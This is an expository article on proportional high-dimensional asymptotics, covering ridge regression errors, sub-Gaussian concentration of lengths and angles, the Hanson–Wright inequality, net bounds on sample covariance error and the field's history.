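# Proportional high-dimensional asymptotics: concentration and generalisation when sample size and input dimension grow together

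## Sample size, input dimension and the fixed-ratio limit

Proportional high-dimensional asymptotics is statistical theory that approximates the errors of estimators on data sets with about as many inputs as samples. The number of samples is n, and the input dimension d is the number of inputs recorded for each sample. Classical theory holds d fixed as n goes to infinity, whereas the proportional theory lets both go to infinity while d/n approaches a constant γ, called the aspect ratio.

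The classical choice was practical because the number of variables used to be small or moderate, as Johnstone points out in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*. With genome sequencing and imaging, one study can now record thousands or even millions of features. In their review *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) name proportional asymptotics and finite-sample guarantees as what statisticians now use in place of classical limits.

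Estimating a mean shows how the fixed-ratio limit differs from the limit with fixed dimension. Suppose each sample is an unknown vector μ with d coordinates, plus independent standard normal noise in every coordinate. The average of n samples misses each coordinate of μ by a random amount with variance 1/n, so the squared distance between the average and μ is about d/n. As n grows, this distance goes to zero if d is fixed, but to γ if d = γn. In the second case, it varies very little from one data set to the next. The squared length of the average likewise converges to the true squared length plus γ, a limit that *Regularized Variational and Spectral Log-Density-Ratio Estimation in the Gaussian Location Model* (2026) obtains directly from the law of large numbers. The estimator's error can therefore be computed in advance, and much of the theory consists of doing this for harder problems.

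### The linear model and its errors

The standard harder problem is linear regression. Sample i consists of an input vector x_i with d coordinates and a response y_i, related by

y_i = x_iᵀβ + ε_i.

Here β is an unknown vector of d coefficients, x_iᵀβ is its inner product with the input x_i, and ε_i is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the input. The inputs also have mean zero, and their true covariance is the d × d matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ]. For any unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the variance of the inputs along u. If we stack the inputs as the rows of an n × d matrix X, and the responses and noise as vectors y and ε, the model becomes y = Xβ + ε. The sample covariance Σ̂ = XᵀX/n estimates Σ from the data.

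Least squares picks the coefficients b that minimise ‖y − Xb‖², the sum of squared errors on the training data. When XᵀX has an inverse, which requires d ≤ n, the answer is β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large coefficients. It minimises (1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖² for some λ > 0, and its solution

β̂_λ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy

exists for every n and d. If d exceeds n and λ shrinks to zero, β̂_λ approaches the minimum-norm interpolator: of all coefficient vectors that fit the training data exactly, the shortest.

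The excess error of an estimate is its expected squared prediction error on a new input x, beyond the noise variance σ² that no predictor can remove. With the training inputs held as they are,

excess error = E[(xᵀβ̂ − xᵀβ)²] = E[(β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β)].

To split it, substitute y = Xβ + ε into the ridge formula. The difference β̂_λ − β then has two parts. One is −λ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β, which would be there even without noise, because the penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. The other is (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Xᵀε/n, which averages to zero over the noise. The cross term therefore vanishes and the excess error is the sum of

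bias = λ² βᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ Σ (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹β,

variance = (σ²/n) Tr[Σ Σ̂ (Σ̂ + λI)⁻²],

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. (By the usual convention, "bias" here means the squared bias.)

Both expressions depend on the training inputs only through Σ̂. If Σ̂ equalled Σ, then with λ = 0 the bias would be zero and the variance would be σ²d/n, the textbook result. How well ridge regression predicts therefore depends on how Σ̂ differs from Σ.

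### Tail bounds, operator norm and union bound

Answering it takes some assumption about how often the inputs take extreme values. The usual one is that they are sub-Gaussian. A mean-zero random variable z is sub-Gaussian if, for some constant C and every t > 0,

P(|z| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/C²).

A standard normal variable and a fair coin flip worth +1 or −1 both satisfy this bound with C² = 2. An exponential variable, even with its mean subtracted, does not satisfy it for any C, because its tail falls only like exp(−t). A random vector is sub-Gaussian if its projection on every unit vector satisfies the bound with the same C. In *Dimension free ridge regression*, Cheng and Montanari (2024) study inputs of the form x = Σ^(1/2)z, where the coordinates of z are independent and sub-Gaussian with variance one. They also allow dependent coordinates, provided that slowly varying convex functions of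 z stay close to their averages.

The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 has operator norm 3, attained along the first axis. The operator norm of the error Σ̂ − Σ is the largest gap between the sample variance and the true variance in any direction. If it is small, the sample variance is close to the true variance in every direction.

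The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, and it lets us control many quantities at once. If each of 1,000 measurements fails with probability one in a million, the chance that any fails is at most one in a thousand, whether or not the failures are related. For sub-Gaussian variables, the resulting bound on the largest grows slowly with the number of variables. The largest of d such variables exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2d exp(−t²/C²), which drops below 1% once t² exceeds C² log(200d). For standard normal variables, that threshold for t is about 4.3 when d = 50 and about 5.7 when d = 50,000.

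### Three regimes

Cheng and Montanari distinguish three settings in which statisticians study ridge regression and similar estimators. The oldest keeps d fixed, lets n go to infinity, and assumes little more than that Σ exists. The sample covariance then converges to Σ, the least-squares estimate converges to β, and the estimation error is approximately normal. Regression software uses this normal approximation to compute standard errors and confidence intervals.

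In the second, d is far larger than n. Useful results then require further assumptions, usually that β is sparse, with only s nonzero coefficients, and that Σ is well conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest eigenvalues are not too far apart. The recommended penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which sets many of them exactly to zero, instead of the sum of squares. The full matrix Σ̂ is still a poor estimate of Σ, but its restriction to any group of coordinates of size comparable to s estimates the corresponding part of Σ well once n is much larger than s log d. With ten relevant inputs among 20,000, s log d is about 99, so a sample of several thousand can be ample even though it is far smaller than d. In this respect the sparse setting behaves much like the classical one, with s log d in place of d.

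The third is the proportional regime, where n and d grow together and β need not be sparse. Here Σ̂ does not converge to Σ in operator norm. Johnstone gives an example with ten observations of ten independent standard normal variables. Every eigenvalue of the true covariance is 1, but the sample eigenvalues in a typical draw range from 0.003 to 3.07. Someone who saw only the sample would wrongly conclude that the variables had strong structure.

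Consistent estimation, with an error that goes to zero, is generally impossible in this regime because the number of observations per coefficient stays at n/d, so information about each coefficient does not accumulate. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, express this through Fisher information, the classical measure of the information that data contain about a parameter, which stays finite per coefficient in their setting. The remaining question is how large the error is. Cheng and Montanari study this in terms of ε-consistency, asking for which sample sizes and data distributions the error of ridge regression falls below a given ε.

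A classification problem shows what an exact answer looks like. Take two equally common classes of normal inputs with identity covariance and centres a distance 2α apart. A classifier that knows the centres errs with probability Φ(−α), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Now estimate each centre by the average of n/2 training samples and assign new inputs to the nearer average. In the proportional limit the error probability becomes

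Φ(−α²/√(α² + γ)),

which Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, recover as a special case of a more general formula. The γ under the root is the squared error in half the difference between the two averages, the same d/n that appeared in estimating a mean. For α = 2 the classifier with known centres errs 2.3% of the time. With as many inputs as samples the trained one errs 3.7% of the time, and more data at the same ratio will not help.

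Exact limits are therefore available in the first and third regimes. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) compares them for linear regression. The errors on the training inputs and on new inputs converge in both regimes, but the limiting formulas differ between the regimes. The proportional result excludes the ratio d/n = 1, where least squares first fits the training data exactly.

### Which limit applies to 1,000 samples and 50 inputs?

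All of this assumes that one knows which regime applies. Cheng and Montanari ask what a statistician should do with n = 1,000 and d = 50. The pair could belong to a sequence in which d is always 50, one in which d = n/20, or one in which d is half of n^(2/3). At n = 1,000,000, these rules give d = 50, 50,000 and 5,000 respectively. The data give no reason to prefer one rule, because they contain only one value of n and one of d. El Karoui (2008), in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance*, had already raised the same difficulty about principal component analysis. Johnstone notes that in statistics, unlike in nuclear physics, where random matrix theory originated, no necessary relation ties the sample size to the number of variables.

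The imagined sequence of growing data sets is a device for deriving a formula, which is useful if it is accurate at the actual n and d. In El Karoui's result, the choice of sequence doesn't matter. For a matrix X of independent standard normal entries, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX has the same limiting distribution whether n/d tends to a constant, to infinity or to zero, as long as both dimensions grow and the eigenvalue is centred and scaled using n and d themselves. The approximation is good even when one dimension is only 10. In 10,000 simulated matrices of size 10 × 1,000, the largest eigenvalue fell below the predicted 95% point 95.3% of the time.

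For regression, the choice between the proportional and classical formulas matters only slightly at these sizes. The proportional formula uses γ = 0.05, while the classical one in effect treats γ as negligible, and for least squares their excess errors differ by about 5%. The proportional answer also tends to reduce to the classical one as γ goes to zero. Donoho and Montanari describe this for robust regression, where the variance returns to its classical value as the number of observations per parameter grows. The proportional formula is therefore the safer default for (1000, 50), at least when Σ is well conditioned. The ratio n/d = 20 also satisfies two old rules of thumb. Crystallographers advised keeping n/d above 5, and the instructor in Donoho's first course on linear models wanted more than 10. The classical approximation deteriorates as d gets closer to n, and in logistic regression,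 as *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis-Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept* (2026) notes, the maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist.

Cheng and Montanari also object in principle to the proportional limit because the data distribution changes with n. Most statisticians think of the distribution as fixed while the sample grows. A hospital that records 50 measurements per patient, for instance, still records 50 after admitting another thousand patients. In the proportional limit, every increase in the sample adds input variables, enlarges Σ and changes β, so the theory needs a further assumption to keep the successive problems comparable. Dobriban and Wager, for example, assume that the distribution of the eigenvalues of Σ converges.

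The objection is right about what the limit literally describes, but it matters less for the formulas. They can be applied to the hospital's data by setting γ = 50/n for each n and treating each result as a separate approximation. The accuracy of each approximation still has to be checked, but it can be good at moderate sizes. Dobriban and Wager's error formula for regularised discriminant analysis, a ridge-like classification method, matched their simulations with n = d = 500. The covariance is a bigger problem, because high-dimensional data often have most of their variance in a few directions. Cheng and Montanari consider this ill-conditioned case the most important one in practice. They see the division into regimes as a reflection of proof techniques more than of any statistical fact, and they derive error formulas for ridge regression that do not require choosing a regime.

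### Origins

Several researchers arrived at the fixed-ratio limit, mostly without knowing of each other. In the Soviet Union it came out of discriminant analysis, the problem of assigning an observation to one of several classes. Serdobolskii (2018), in *Multiparameter Methods are the New Field in Statistics*, credits the theory to Andrei Kolmogorov, who made calculations of this kind in 1967. According to Dobriban and Wager, Kolmogorov apparently never published on the subject. Šarūnas Raudys published the error rate for classes with identity covariance in 1967. Deev's (1970) *Representation of statistics of discriminant analysis, and asymptotic expansion*, which Kolmogorov presented to the Soviet Academy's journal, treated dimensions comparable with the sample size. Also in 1967, Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the limiting distribution of the eigenvalues of Σ̂ at a fixed aspect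 ratio, which became the field's main mathematical tool. More than thirty years later, Raudys and Young (2004) wrote in *Results in statistical discriminant analysis* that most of the Soviet work on discriminant analysis was still unknown to Western statisticians.

In the West the starting point was robust regression, which limits the influence of outliers. Huber (1973), in *Robust Regression*, let the number of parameters grow with n and found that an expansion in powers of d/n agreed with simulations, in most cases down to four observations per parameter. Huber listed growth conditions from the strictest, bounded d, through d³/n → 0 and d/n → 0 to the weakest, d/n below 1, and proved results under the stricter ones. As Bickel (2012) recounts in *Robustness and High Dimensional Data*, once d/n tends to a positive constant, some combination of the least-squares coefficients has an error that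 is not asymptotically normal (normal noise is the obvious exception). According to Donoho and Montanari, statisticians took about forty years to catch up with the weaker conditions on Huber's list.

Physicists reached the same limit through statistical mechanics. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) explains that in the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner applied the statistical mechanics of disordered materials to the weights of a simple neural network, treating the training examples as the fixed disorder. Her method gives the network's capacity for random labels. A single linear threshold unit with d inputs can typically fit up to 2d random examples, so the critical value of n/d is 2. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) traces this value to Thomas Cover in 1965 as well as to Gardner. Around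 1990 several groups used Gardner's method to calculate complete learning curves, the typical training and test errors as functions of the number of examples, for particular one- and two-layer networks. *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019) reports that some of these curves contained abrupt transitions from poor to good generalisation, which the worst-case bounds of the time did not predict.

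## Lengths and inner products of high-dimensional vectors

In the proportional regime, simpler functions of the inputs become predictable as d grows, even though Σ̂ does not converge to Σ. The exact error formulas depend on these functions, the most basic of which are the length of one input and the inner product of two. Each is computed from a sum of d terms, and when the terms are independent, their random deviations largely cancel.

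Below, z is a vector with d independent coordinates, each with mean zero, variance one and the same sub-Gaussian constant C. The letter c stands for a small positive number that does not depend on d, n or C and may change between formulas.

### The length of one vector

The squared length ‖z‖² = z₁² + … + z_d² has mean d, because each term has mean one. Its variance is d times the variance of a single term. For standard normal coordinates, each term has variance 2, so the standard deviation of ‖z‖² is √(2d). Writing ‖z‖² = d + s gives ‖z‖ ≈ √d + s/(2√d), so a deviation s of size √(2d) changes the length by about 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, whatever the dimension. For example, a standard normal vector with a million coordinates has a length of about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

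Almost all draws therefore land in a thin shell around the sphere of radius √d. The normal density is highest at the origin, but a ball with a radius much smaller than √d has so little volume in high dimensions that almost no draws land in it, as Vershynin (2025) explains in *High-Dimensional Probability*. If the coordinates are instead coin flips worth +1 or −1, every vector has length exactly √d.

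A standard deviation is enough to describe one vector. To cover n vectors with a union bound, the probability of a large deviation must be far below 1/n, and the variance alone guarantees only a probability that falls like 1/t². Bernstein's inequality gives much smaller probabilities. It applies to variables with exponential tails, and the squares z_j² are of this kind, since

P(z_j² ≥ t) = P(|z_j| ≥ √t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/C²).

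Suppose Y₁, …, Y_d are independent with mean zero, and P(|Y_j| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t/K) for every t > 0. Bernstein's inequality is then

P(|Y₁ + … + Y_d| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c min{t²/(K²d), t/K}).

The minimum comes from a limit on the parameter λ in the proof. Let S be the sum. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality bounds P(S ≥ t) by exp(−λt) times the mean of exp(λS). By independence, that mean is a product of d factors, each at most exp(bλ²K²) for some constant b, provided λ is no larger than about 1/K. For larger λ, the mean of exp(λY_j) can be infinite. Without this restriction, the best λ would be proportional to t/(K²d), which gives the term t²/(K²d). Once t exceeds roughly Kd, this λ is too large, and the largest permitted value gives the term t/K instead. Some exponential tail is unavoidable, because a single Y_j can already have one. Vershynin finds it surprising that the tail of the whole sum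 is no heavier than that of its worst term.

Now take Y_j = z_j² − 1, for which K is proportional to C². Measured relative to d, the deviation of the squared length satisfies

P(|‖z‖²/d − 1| ≥ u) ≤ 2 exp(−(cd/C⁴) min{u, u²}).

If ‖z‖/√d differs from 1 by at least δ, then ‖z‖²/d differs from 1 by at least the larger of δ and δ². Setting u to that larger value makes min{u, u²} equal to δ² in every case. With δ = t/√d, the result is norm concentration:

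P(|‖z‖ − √d| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−ct²/C⁴).

The right-hand side no longer depends on the dimension or has an exponential tail, because taking the square root shrinks large deviations. The sub-Gaussian assumption is needed only to make the tail probabilities this small. Vershynin notes that bounded fourth moments of the coordinates are enough to keep the variance of the length bounded.

Norm concentration also explains why the squared error in estimating a mean varies little from one data set to the next. The error is z/√n, where z is a standard normal vector, so the squared error is ‖z‖²/n. With d = 1,000 and n = 2,000, it has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.022.

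Real inputs rarely have the same variance in every direction. For x = Σ^(1/2)z the mean squared length is Tr Σ, and a theorem that Rudelson and Vershynin (2013) prove in *Hanson-Wright inequality and sub-gaussian concentration* gives

P(|‖x‖ − √(Tr Σ)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−ct²/(C⁴‖Σ‖)),

where ‖Σ‖, the operator norm, is the variance in the most variable direction. The length now fluctuates by up to about √‖Σ‖ around √(Tr Σ). Relative to the length, that is one over the square root of Tr Σ/‖Σ‖. This ratio is the effective rank, a count of the directions that matter, and it takes over the role of d. Suppose that 999 directions have variance 1 and one has variance 1,000. The effective rank is then about 2, and the squared length is about 999 + 1,000g² with g standard normal. The length is near 32 when g is close to zero and near 71 when g = 2, so a large d does not by itself make the length predictable.

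### The angle between two vectors

Let w be another vector of the same kind as z, and independent of it. The inner product zᵀw is the sum of the products z_j w_j, each with mean zero and variance one. It is therefore of order √d, whereas the inner product of z with itself is about d. A product of two sub-Gaussian variables has an exponential tail, so Bernstein's inequality applies again:

P(|zᵀw| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c min{t²/(C⁴d), t/C²}).

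The cosine of the angle between z and w is zᵀw divided by the product of their lengths, which are both close to √d. The cosine is of order 1/√d, so the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

The same conclusion follows from lengths alone, through the identity 4zᵀw = ‖z + w‖² − ‖z − w‖². Both squared lengths on the right are close to 2d, and their difference is only of order √d. *Sub-Gaussian HDLSS Principal Component Analysis* (2026) uses this identity with a fixed symmetric matrix A between the vectors to bound zᵀAw.

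When directions are spread uniformly over the sphere, as those of standard normal vectors are, the angle θ between two independent directions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2) (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013, *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*). In the plane this density is constant, so every angle between 0° and 180° is equally likely. As d grows, the density concentrates around 90°. The deviation from a right angle, rescaled by √(d − 2), is close to normal from about d = 5 onwards. At d = 1,000 the standard deviation of the angle is 1.8°, so about 73% of pairs meet at an angle between 88° and 92°.

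### All points and all pairs at once

By the union bound, the probability that any of the n lengths differs from √d by t or more is at most 2n exp(−ct²/C⁴), which becomes small once t is a sufficiently large multiple of C²√(log n). Taking the union bound over pairs of vectors instead at most doubles the logarithm, because there are n(n − 1)/2 < n² pairs. As long as log n is smaller than d, with high probability all inner products between different vectors are at most of order √(d log n), and all cosines are at most of order √(log n/d). This bound on the cosines goes to zero when n and d grow in proportion.

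For n = 2,000 standard normal vectors in d = 1,000 dimensions, a typical length is √1,000 ≈ 31.6, and the lengths have a standard deviation of 0.71. The most extreme of 2,000 normal variables typically lies about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the largest deviation from the typical length is about 2.5. By the union bound, all 2,000 lengths lie between 28.4 and 34.8 with a probability of about 99%.

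The sample contains 1,999,000 pairs. A single cosine is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√d ≈ 0.032, and the chance that it exceeds a in absolute value falls roughly like exp(−da²/2). Multiplied by the number of pairs, this reaches one at

a = √(2 log(1,999,000)/1,000) ≈ 0.17.

Even the least orthogonal of two million pairs therefore meets at an angle of about 80° or 100°. The same calculation at other sizes, with n/d held at 2, shows how the logarithm loses to the dimension:

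| d | n | Typical length | Largest deviation of a length | Typical cosine | Largest cosine (union bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 0.100 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 31.6 | 2.5 | 0.032 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 100.0 | 2.9 | 0.010 | 0.06 |

At a fixed dimension, the largest cosine grows slowly with the number of vectors. With d = 1,000, increasing the number of vectors from two thousand to two million raises the estimate only from 0.17 to 0.24.

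The estimate of 0.17 is slightly too high, mostly because exp(−da²/2) overstates the normal tail. Cai and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of the extreme angles when n and d both grow, under which the typical largest cosine for these sizes is about 0.16 in absolute value. They connect this number to spurious correlation. If a researcher measures 2,000 unrelated variables on 1,000 subjects, some pair will typically have a correlation of about 0.16 by chance. In their simulations of 50 points in 30 dimensions, the limit law for fixed d, under which the smallest angle shrinks to zero, fitted the smallest angles badly. They recommend the limit law in which both n and d grow.

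A d-dimensional space holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but Vershynin uses the same union bound to show that it holds at least e^(cd) directions whose pairwise cosines are all below 0.01, where c is a positive constant.

Small cosines can still add up. In the example with d = 1,000, each vector has 1,999 inner products of typical size 32 with the others. Their squares sum to about two million, while the square of the vector's inner product with itself is only about one million. Bounding the inner product of every pair therefore does not control how the vectors behave in every direction, which is the subject of the next section.

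### The Hanson–Wright inequality

The bias and variance of ridge regression contain matrices, so the error formulas need more than plain lengths. They need quadratic forms zᵀAz, where A is a d × d matrix. The mean is easy: E[z_i z_j] is one if i = j and zero otherwise, so E[zᵀAz] = Tr A. The Hanson–Wright inequality bounds the deviation from it. For any fixed matrix A,

P(|zᵀAz − Tr A| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−c min{t²/(C⁴‖A‖_F²), t/(C²‖A‖)}).

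Here ‖A‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A, and ‖A‖ is the operator norm.

Both terms have a simple meaning when z is standard normal and A is symmetric. Rotating the coordinates turns A into a diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues a₁, …, a_d and leaves the distribution of z unchanged. The quadratic form becomes a₁g₁² + … + a_d g_d², where the g_j are independent standard normals. This sum has variance 2(a₁² + … + a_d²) = 2‖A‖_F², which sets the scale of ordinary deviations. Very large deviations come from the single term with the largest |a_j|, which has an exponential tail of scale ‖A‖.

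Other distributions need more work, because a rotation destroys the independence of the coordinates. Rudelson and Vershynin split the form into two parts. The diagonal part is a weighted sum of squares, which Bernstein's inequality bounds. In the off-diagonal part, they make the two factors of each product independent, replace both with normal variables, and then rotate. *An Elementary Proof of the Hanson-Wright Inequality* (Ziemann, 2025) replaces the coordinates with normal ones one at a time, so it doesn't need to make the factors independent. Hanson and Wright's original version had the operator norm of the matrix of absolute values |a_ij| in place of ‖A‖. For a symmetric 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random signs, ‖A‖ is about 63, while the operator norm of the matrix of absolute values is 1,000.

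Setting A equal to the identity matrix gives zᵀAz = ‖z‖², Tr A = ‖A‖_F² = d and ‖A‖ = 1, so the inequality becomes the Bernstein bound for the squared length. The constants are loose. With Ziemann's explicit values, the bound guarantees that the squared length of a standard normal vector with d = 1,000 lies within 651 of its mean with probability 99%, while the true figure is about 115. For normal vectors the inequality has the right order in general, as Adamczak (2014) notes in *A note on the Hanson-Wright inequality for random vectors with dependencies*, crediting Rafał Latała. The inequality is useful for proving that a fluctuation vanishes in the limit, but too loose for computing error bars.

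For inputs x = Σ^(1/2)z with general covariance, Cheng and Montanari use the inequality in the form xᵀMx ≈ Tr(ΣM). If M and Σ have bounded operator norms, the Frobenius norm of Σ^(1/2)MΣ^(1/2) is at most of order √d, so xᵀMx/n differs from Tr(ΣM)/n by at most order √d/n. In the proportional regime this difference goes to zero like 1/√n, while Tr(ΣM)/n usually stays away from zero, so the random quantity xᵀMx/n can be replaced by the deterministic Tr(ΣM)/n.

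### The matrix must not depend on the vector

These results require A to be fixed or independent of z. If A is random but independent of z, the inequality holds for each possible value of A and therefore overall. If A depends on z, the inequality can fail. For example, let A = zzᵀ/‖z‖², the projection onto the direction of z. Its trace and both its norms equal one, so the inequality would put zᵀAz within a few units of one, but the actual value is ‖z‖², which is about d.

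Regression often produces such matrices. With 600 normal inputs in 1,000 dimensions, one example is the projection A onto the directions orthogonal to all of them. For a new input z, the quadratic form zᵀAz is the squared distance from z to the subspace spanned by the 600 inputs. The trace of A is 400, so the distance is close to √400 = 20, with fluctuations of about 0.7, whereas it is zero for each of the original 600 inputs.

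In ridge regression, the matrix in the quadratic form is the resolvent (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹, which depends on every training input. Louart and Couillet (2018), in *Concentration of Measure and Large Random Matrices*, therefore remove one input x_i from Σ̂ before applying concentration to the quadratic form in x_i, then use an exact matrix identity to put it back. Let q be x_iᵀ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹x_i/n computed with x_i left out of Σ̂. With x_i included, the value is q/(1 + q). In the proportional regime q converges to a positive number, so ignoring the dependence would give the wrong limit.

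### Which inputs have concentrated lengths?

Independent sub-Gaussian coordinates of z are one sufficient condition, with x = Σ^(1/2)z allowing for correlation between the coordinates of x. Louart and Couillet consider this form restrictive, even disputable, for real data. The alternative that Cheng and Montanari allow for dependent coordinates is convex concentration. It requires that for some constant C, every t > 0 and every convex function f that never changes faster than its argument, so that |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ ‖u − v‖,

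P(|f(z) − E f(z)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/C²).

The length ‖z‖ is a convex function of z with bounded slope, so it concentrates by assumption. The assumption does not cover the quadratic form zᵀAz directly, because its slope grows with ‖z‖. When A has nonnegative eigenvalues, the form is convex, and Adamczak replaces it with a convex function of bounded slope that equals it except on an event of very small probability. The assumption applies to this replacement. Splitting a general matrix into its positive and negative parts then gives the Hanson–Wright inequality without requiring independent coordinates, and without the factors of log d in an earlier bound by Vu and Wang.

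Michel Talagrand proved convex concentration for vectors with independent bounded coordinates, and it also holds for sampling without replacement and for densities whose logarithm is strongly concave. The restriction to convex functions matters for discrete data. Vectors of coin flips satisfy convex concentration, but some non-convex functions that change no faster than their argument still vary by an amount of order d^(1/4) on them. Normal vectors concentrate for both convex and non-convex functions, and any transformation that stretches distances by at most a bounded factor preserves this stronger property. Louart and Couillet point out that the property therefore holds for the output of a neural-network layer applied to normal inputs, where the output coordinates depend on one another nonlinearly. Neither of Cheng and Montanari's two conditions implies the other, since some vectors with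 independent sub-Gaussian coordinates do not satisfy convex concentration with any constant that stays fixed as d grows.

The length need not concentrate under the weaker assumption that every one-dimensional projection of the vector is sub-Gaussian with the same constant. For example, let x be the zero vector with probability 1/2 and √2 times a standard normal vector otherwise. The covariance of x is the identity. Every projection on a unit vector is either zero or normal with variance 2, so it satisfies the sub-Gaussian bound with C² = 4 in every dimension. But for d = 1,000 the length is zero half the time and about 44.7 the other half, rather than close to √d ≈ 31.6. Concentration also fails without the zero vector. Multiplying a standard normal vector by √0.5 or √1.5 with equal probability gives lengths of about 22.4 and 38.7. In both examples the coordinates are uncorrelated but share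 a random scale, which averaging over coordinates does not remove.

Sub-Gaussian projections still give upper bounds. Vershynin proves that the length of such a vector exceeds C(√d + t), for some constant C, with probability at most exp(−t²). The inner product of two independent vectors z and w also remains at most of order √d, because once w is fixed, zᵀw is a projection of z multiplied by ‖w‖. A Hanson–Wright upper bound also holds for quadratic forms whose matrices have nonnegative eigenvalues. No corresponding lower bound is possible, since the vector may be zero with probability 1/2.

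## The sample covariance and the union bound over directions

The pairwise inner products already show that Σ̂ is wrong in some directions. Take n = 2,000 standard normal inputs in d = 1,000 dimensions, and let u be the unit vector along the first input x₁. The sample variance along u is

uᵀΣ̂u = Σ_i (x_iᵀx₁)² / (n‖x₁‖²).

The numerator is the sum of squared inner products computed at the end of this example in the previous section, about three million. The denominator is about two million, so the sample variance is about 1.5, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. At other sizes, the same calculation gives a sample variance of about 1 + γ. In a direction chosen before seeing the data, the sample variance deviates from 1 by only about √(2/n) ≈ 0.03. A bound on the operator norm must hold for directions like u that depend on the data, and the simplest way to ensure this is to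 prove a bound that holds for every direction at once.

### The net argument

Suppose Σ = I and that the projection of the inputs on every unit vector is sub-Gaussian with the same constant C. Since Σ̂ − I is symmetric, its operator norm is the largest value of |uᵀ(Σ̂ − I)u| over all unit vectors u. The union bound needs a finite list of events, but there are infinitely many unit vectors. The argument, which Vershynin sets out in full, therefore uses a net, a finite set of points that comes close to every point of the sphere.

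To build the net, choose points on the unit sphere one after another, each more than 1/4 away from all earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every point of the sphere is then within 1/4 of a chosen point. To count the chosen points, put a ball of radius 1/8 around each. These balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside the ball of radius 9/8 around the origin. Volume in d dimensions grows like the dth power of the radius, so the number of points is at most

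(9/8)^d / (1/8)^d = 9^d.

For one point v of the net, vᵀ(Σ̂ − I)v is the average of the n independent terms (x_iᵀv)² − 1. Each has mean zero and an exponential tail, so Bernstein's inequality gives

P(|vᵀ(Σ̂ − I)v| ≥ a) ≤ 2 exp(−cn min{a²/C⁴, a/C²}).

The union bound multiplies the right-hand side by 9^d, which adds d log 9 to the exponent. To compensate, set a = C² max{δ, δ²} with δ = B√((d + t)/n), where B is a constant. The minimum is then δ², and the total probability is at most

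2 exp(d log 9 − cB²(d + t)),

which is below 2 exp(−t) if B is large enough.

It remains to pass from the net to the whole sphere. Write E for Σ̂ − I, let u be a unit vector with |uᵀEu| = ‖E‖, and let v be a point of the net within 1/4 of u. Then

uᵀEu − vᵀEv = uᵀE(u − v) + (u − v)ᵀEv,

and each term on the right is at most ‖E‖/4 in absolute value. Hence |vᵀEv| is at least ‖E‖/2, and the operator norm is at most twice the largest value on the net. With probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−t),

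‖Σ̂ − I‖ ≤ 2C² max{δ, δ²}.

For fixed t, the bound is of order √(d/n) or d/n, whichever is larger. For a general covariance Σ, it grows by a factor of at most ‖Σ‖, because inputs x = Σ^(1/2)z satisfy Σ̂ − Σ = Σ^(1/2)EΣ^(1/2), where E is now the error of the sample covariance of z.

The result is much weaker than the bounds for lengths and angles because the union bound has to cover so many directions. The union bound over all two million pairs of inputs contributes a logarithm of about 14.5, which is negligible next to n = 2,000. A net in 1,000 dimensions contributes 1,000 log 9 ≈ 2,197, which is comparable to n.

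In another respect, the argument requires less than norm concentration does, because it uses only one-dimensional projections of the inputs. It therefore applies to the randomly scaled vectors from the previous section, such as the one that is zero half the time, even though their lengths do not concentrate.

### A constant error at a fixed ratio

If d stays fixed, the bound falls like 1/√n and the sample covariance is consistent. If d = γn, the bound is a constant multiple of the larger of √γ and γ, so increasing n with γ fixed does not reduce it. This alone doesn't prove that the error stays large, since an upper bound may be loose.

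A short argument shows that the operator norm of Σ̂ − I does stay large. Suppose the inputs are standard normal and u is any fixed unit vector. Each input x_i is the sum of its part along u and an orthogonal remainder w_i, which is independent of x_iᵀu. Then Σ̂u equals (uᵀΣ̂u)u plus the average of the n vectors (x_iᵀu)w_i. The first term is close to u. The second is a random vector with d − 1 coordinates, each with variance about 1/n, so by norm concentration its length is close to √(d/n) = √γ. The matrix Σ̂ − I therefore maps any fixed unit vector u to a vector of length about √γ. This vector is almost entirely orthogonal to u, so it has little effect on uᵀΣ̂u. Together with the error of γ along a training input, this gives a lower bound of the same order as the upper bound.

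Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, use both arguments to prove a two-sided result for normal inputs with any covariance. With r = Tr Σ/‖Σ‖, the effective rank, and a constant B that depends on neither the sizes nor Σ,

(1/B) ‖Σ‖ max{√(r/n), r/n} ≤ E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ ≤ B ‖Σ‖ max{√(r/n), r/n}.

When Σ = I, the effective rank is d, so the net argument has the right order.

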